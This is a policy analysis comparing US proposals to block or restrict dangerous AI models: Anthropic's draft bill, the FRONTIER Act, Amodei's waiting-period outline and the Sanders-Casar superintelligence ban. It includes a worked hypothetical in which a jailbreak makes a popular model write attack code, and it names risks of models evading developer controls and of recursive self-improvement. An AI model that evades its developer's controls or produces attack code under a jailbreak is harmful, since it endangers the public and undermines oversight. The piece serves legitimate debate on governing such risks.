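On 10 June, two days before the order against its own models, Anthropic argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should have legal authority to block dangerous AI releases. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed the draft was genuine, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

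The harm threshold in Anthropic's proposed bill is similar to the FRONTIER Act's. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) describes the bill's threshold as a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The government could block either the release or the use of a model, so the bill would apply to models already in service.

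But Commerce could not issue the order itself. It would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, but leave child safety laws alone. Anthropic's bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That would probably defeat Florida's request to halt OpenAI's new models, but not its request to keep children off ChatGPT. After the leak, Anthropic promised to revise the wording (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

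### Amodei's outline and the Sanders-Casar ban

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a loop. The wait would not depend on proof that the particular model was dangerous, but somebody would have to decide what counts as "much stronger".

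The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw AI that far surpasses humans, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), argues that the ban would cover current systems. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, a position somewhat closer to Amodei's.

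| Proposal | Who decides | What would justify stopping a model | Models already in use | How a restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The developer chooses whether to take part | Nothing, since there is no power to block | Outside the scheme, which concerns access before release | Early access lasts up to 30 days |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Covered | It lapses, the secretary rescinds it, or a review sets it aside |
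| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, after Commerce petitions | A foreseeable, imminent risk that Commerce proves in court | Covered | The court's order sets the terms |
| Amodei's outline | The government | Risky training, or a large jump in ability | Mostly aimed at the next model | The wait ends after perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Congress, by defining what is illegal | Superintelligence or a listed "precursor" trait | Covered if they have a listed trait | Congress would have to change a permanent ban |

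Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were also drafting a bill. In September, when they had not yet published the text, Semafor reported a view that theirs was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological or nuclear risks. If it covers only those risks, it would not help with a model that is good at hacking.

### A jailbreak on the third day

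Suppose an American company launches a model on Monday and 60 million people are using it by Thursday. That morning, a researcher shows the White House a jailbreak that gets the model to write working attack code. The company replies that the code exploits an old, minor flaw and that rival models can write it too.

The executive order let the government test the model before Monday, if the company agreed. On Thursday, officials can only ask the company for changes. They would need to use another law, such as export controls, to issue an order that the company could contest.

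Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could send a provisional order that evening. The bill allows an order to restrict only particular users, purposes or means of access, and to depend on whether a safeguard is in place. The secretary could therefore forbid cybersecurity tasks until the company had a filter that blocked the jailbreak, and leave the rest of the service running.

Some invented numbers show why this flexibility matters. Suppose that a full shutdown costs the company and its users $20 million a day, while a ban on security tasks costs $1 million. If the jailbreak is as serious as officials fear, each day online carries a 5% chance of a $1 billion attack, an expected loss of $50 million. Assume that either order would prevent the attack. The order is worth its cost if the probability that officials are right is higher than:

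Full shutdown: $20 million ÷ $50 million = 40%

Ban on security tasks: $1 million ÷ $50 million = 2%

Perhaps nobody will know on Thursday evening whether the probability is closer to 5% or 50%. That uncertainty is a good reason to restrict the dangerous use first.

The company would have to obey the order while contesting it. Its best argument would be that one exploit for a minor flaw falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Its point about rival models is weaker than it looks, because the bill excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere in a similar form only if the other source isn't a "foundation model", a term that includes rival chatbots. The company could reply that help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and anyone can use those chatbots. A judge might have to decide how to reconcile the two clauses.

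The government might also never hear about the jailbreak. Developers would have to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but a researcher's demonstration does not seem to qualify if nobody has suffered harm and the company still controls the model. A licensed evaluator who concluded that the jailbreak posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

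Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to write a petition, and the model would stay online unless a judge ordered otherwise. Judges can rule quickly, as Judge Laurel Beeler did in 2020 when she blocked the WeChat ban the day after Commerce published its details, though the users suing had already had weeks to prepare. Here Commerce would have to reproduce the jailbreak and explain how it could lead to mass casualties or enormous losses, so a ruling within a week or two would be fast. The company could dispute every factual claim and point to the disruption for 60 million people, and on these facts it would probably win. If the jailbreak had unlocked expert hacking ability, Commerce would have a much stronger case, but attackers might have had days to use the model before a ruling.

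Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside AI companies could help with either bill. Evaluators with the same access as employees might be able to repeat the test on Thursday afternoon and tell both sides what the model did. The power to block training would be less useful because this model is already trained.

Under the Sanders-Casar ban, a model with a listed "precursor" trait would be illegal even if its filter were perfect, so the jailbreak would hardly matter. The company would have to argue that the model didn't meet the definition.

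### Whether officials or judges should act first

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that Anthropic's draft made him "viscerally angry". He objects that it requires the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it online. The judge would consider some of that harm anyway when deciding whether the risk was serious enough. But the imbalance could matter in a close case, especially when the users who would lose the model are easy to identify and the victims of an attack are not.

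Anthropic's plan for evaluators is harder to defend. Evaluators would register with Commerce but certify themselves, and the companies could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The FRONTIER Act would instead require evaluators to have a government licence and show they were independent of the industry. Anthropic's draft also gives Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators later, so Congress would have to fix any problem.

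Hashim thinks the draft reads as if a company wrote it to protect itself after the government targeted it. That criticism is fair, but after the June order Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved.

The FRONTIER Act would give this power to a political appointee who could overrule the department's own AI expert. The secretary could also misuse it more easily because an order can single out "particular persons or categories of persons". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, examined the June draft's implications for free speech and noted that the administration had just forced two models offline without a public explanation. The bill would at least require reasons, which would give a company something specific to dispute, but they would be less useful if the secretary's evidence was classified.

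### Regulatory capture and the case for a ban

Amodei's outline was poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted that critics of the company's June proposals would accuse it of trying to lock in its dominance.

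The accusation seems to fit the waiting period better than the outside assessments. The FRONTIER Act's assessments apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so start-ups would be exempt. Anthropic (2026) proposed lower thresholds, but they would still cover only companies with over $500 million in annual AI revenue or over $1 billion in annual research spending. The waiting period looks more convenient for a leading company, because competitors have fewer chances to overtake it if every developer has to wait 90 days between big improvements.

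*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a different objection, asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason for Congress to write its own bill, though some of the safeguards a self-interested company suggests may still be good.

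Others think waiting for evidence about a particular model is too risky. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe requires many years of slower progress, far more than America's lead over China allows. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

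Amodei calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and the world would lose its benefits. He also believes that companies can make the risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. The disagreement depends largely on how close researchers are to controlling systems much smarter than themselves. If they need another decade, a law that blocks one model after somebody finds a jailbreak won't give them enough time. A long pause would have large downsides if they are nearly there, and might let a less careful developer take the lead.

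### Downloaded copies and foreign models

A FRONTIER Act order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knew about the order and worked with them on the forbidden activity. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model. This would make it harder for a company to avoid an order by changing the model slightly and renaming it.

The FRONTIER Act would do much less about copies that people had already downloaded. A site that kept offering the files might be working with the developer, but a student running a copy at home probably isn't. Anthropic's draft would have the same gap. For open-weight models, the Act's power over development therefore matters more than its power over use.

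The FRONTIER Act could be hard to enforce against foreign developers. It covers companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese company with American customers. But a company with no American staff or assets could ignore the order, just as DeepSeek's owners rejected Italy's authority. Officials would then have to pursue American hosts and app stores.

### Keeping hospitals and security teams running

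The FRONTIER Act requires a timeline for compliance, so the secretary could give some users longer than others. But its rules on what an order must contain set no minimum period for winding down. Users of Fable 5 had only hours, while Kaspersky's American customers had just over three months to replace their antivirus software and Congress gave TikTok 270 days.

A hospital might use an AI model to summarise patients' records. If that model were suspended, staff would need to test a replacement before relying on it, because it might leave out an allergy or misread an abbreviation. The hospital doesn't need the model's hacking ability, so an order that suspended only security tasks could let the hospital keep using the model as normal. If officials could not separate the dangerous ability from the rest, they could let approved hospitals keep using the model for 30 days, with extra monitoring.

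Security teams are harder to protect because they need the ability that makes the model dangerous. A team searching its own network for flaws may type the same request as a criminal. Officials therefore have to approve organisations instead of purposes, as Lutnick did for Mythos 5 on 26 June. The approval took two weeks, but officials could have restored access much sooner if they had prepared a list of hospitals, power companies and security teams before any emergency.

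Giving everyone a wind-down period would also give attackers weeks to use the jailbreak. In a real emergency, it might be better to send requests to an older model. Fable 5 already does this when its filter blocks a request, and a FRONTIER Act order could allow the company to do it for all requests. Customers' software would keep working, though some answers would be worse. The provider would need enough computing power to run the older model for everyone, and a hospital would still need to have tested that model beforehand.
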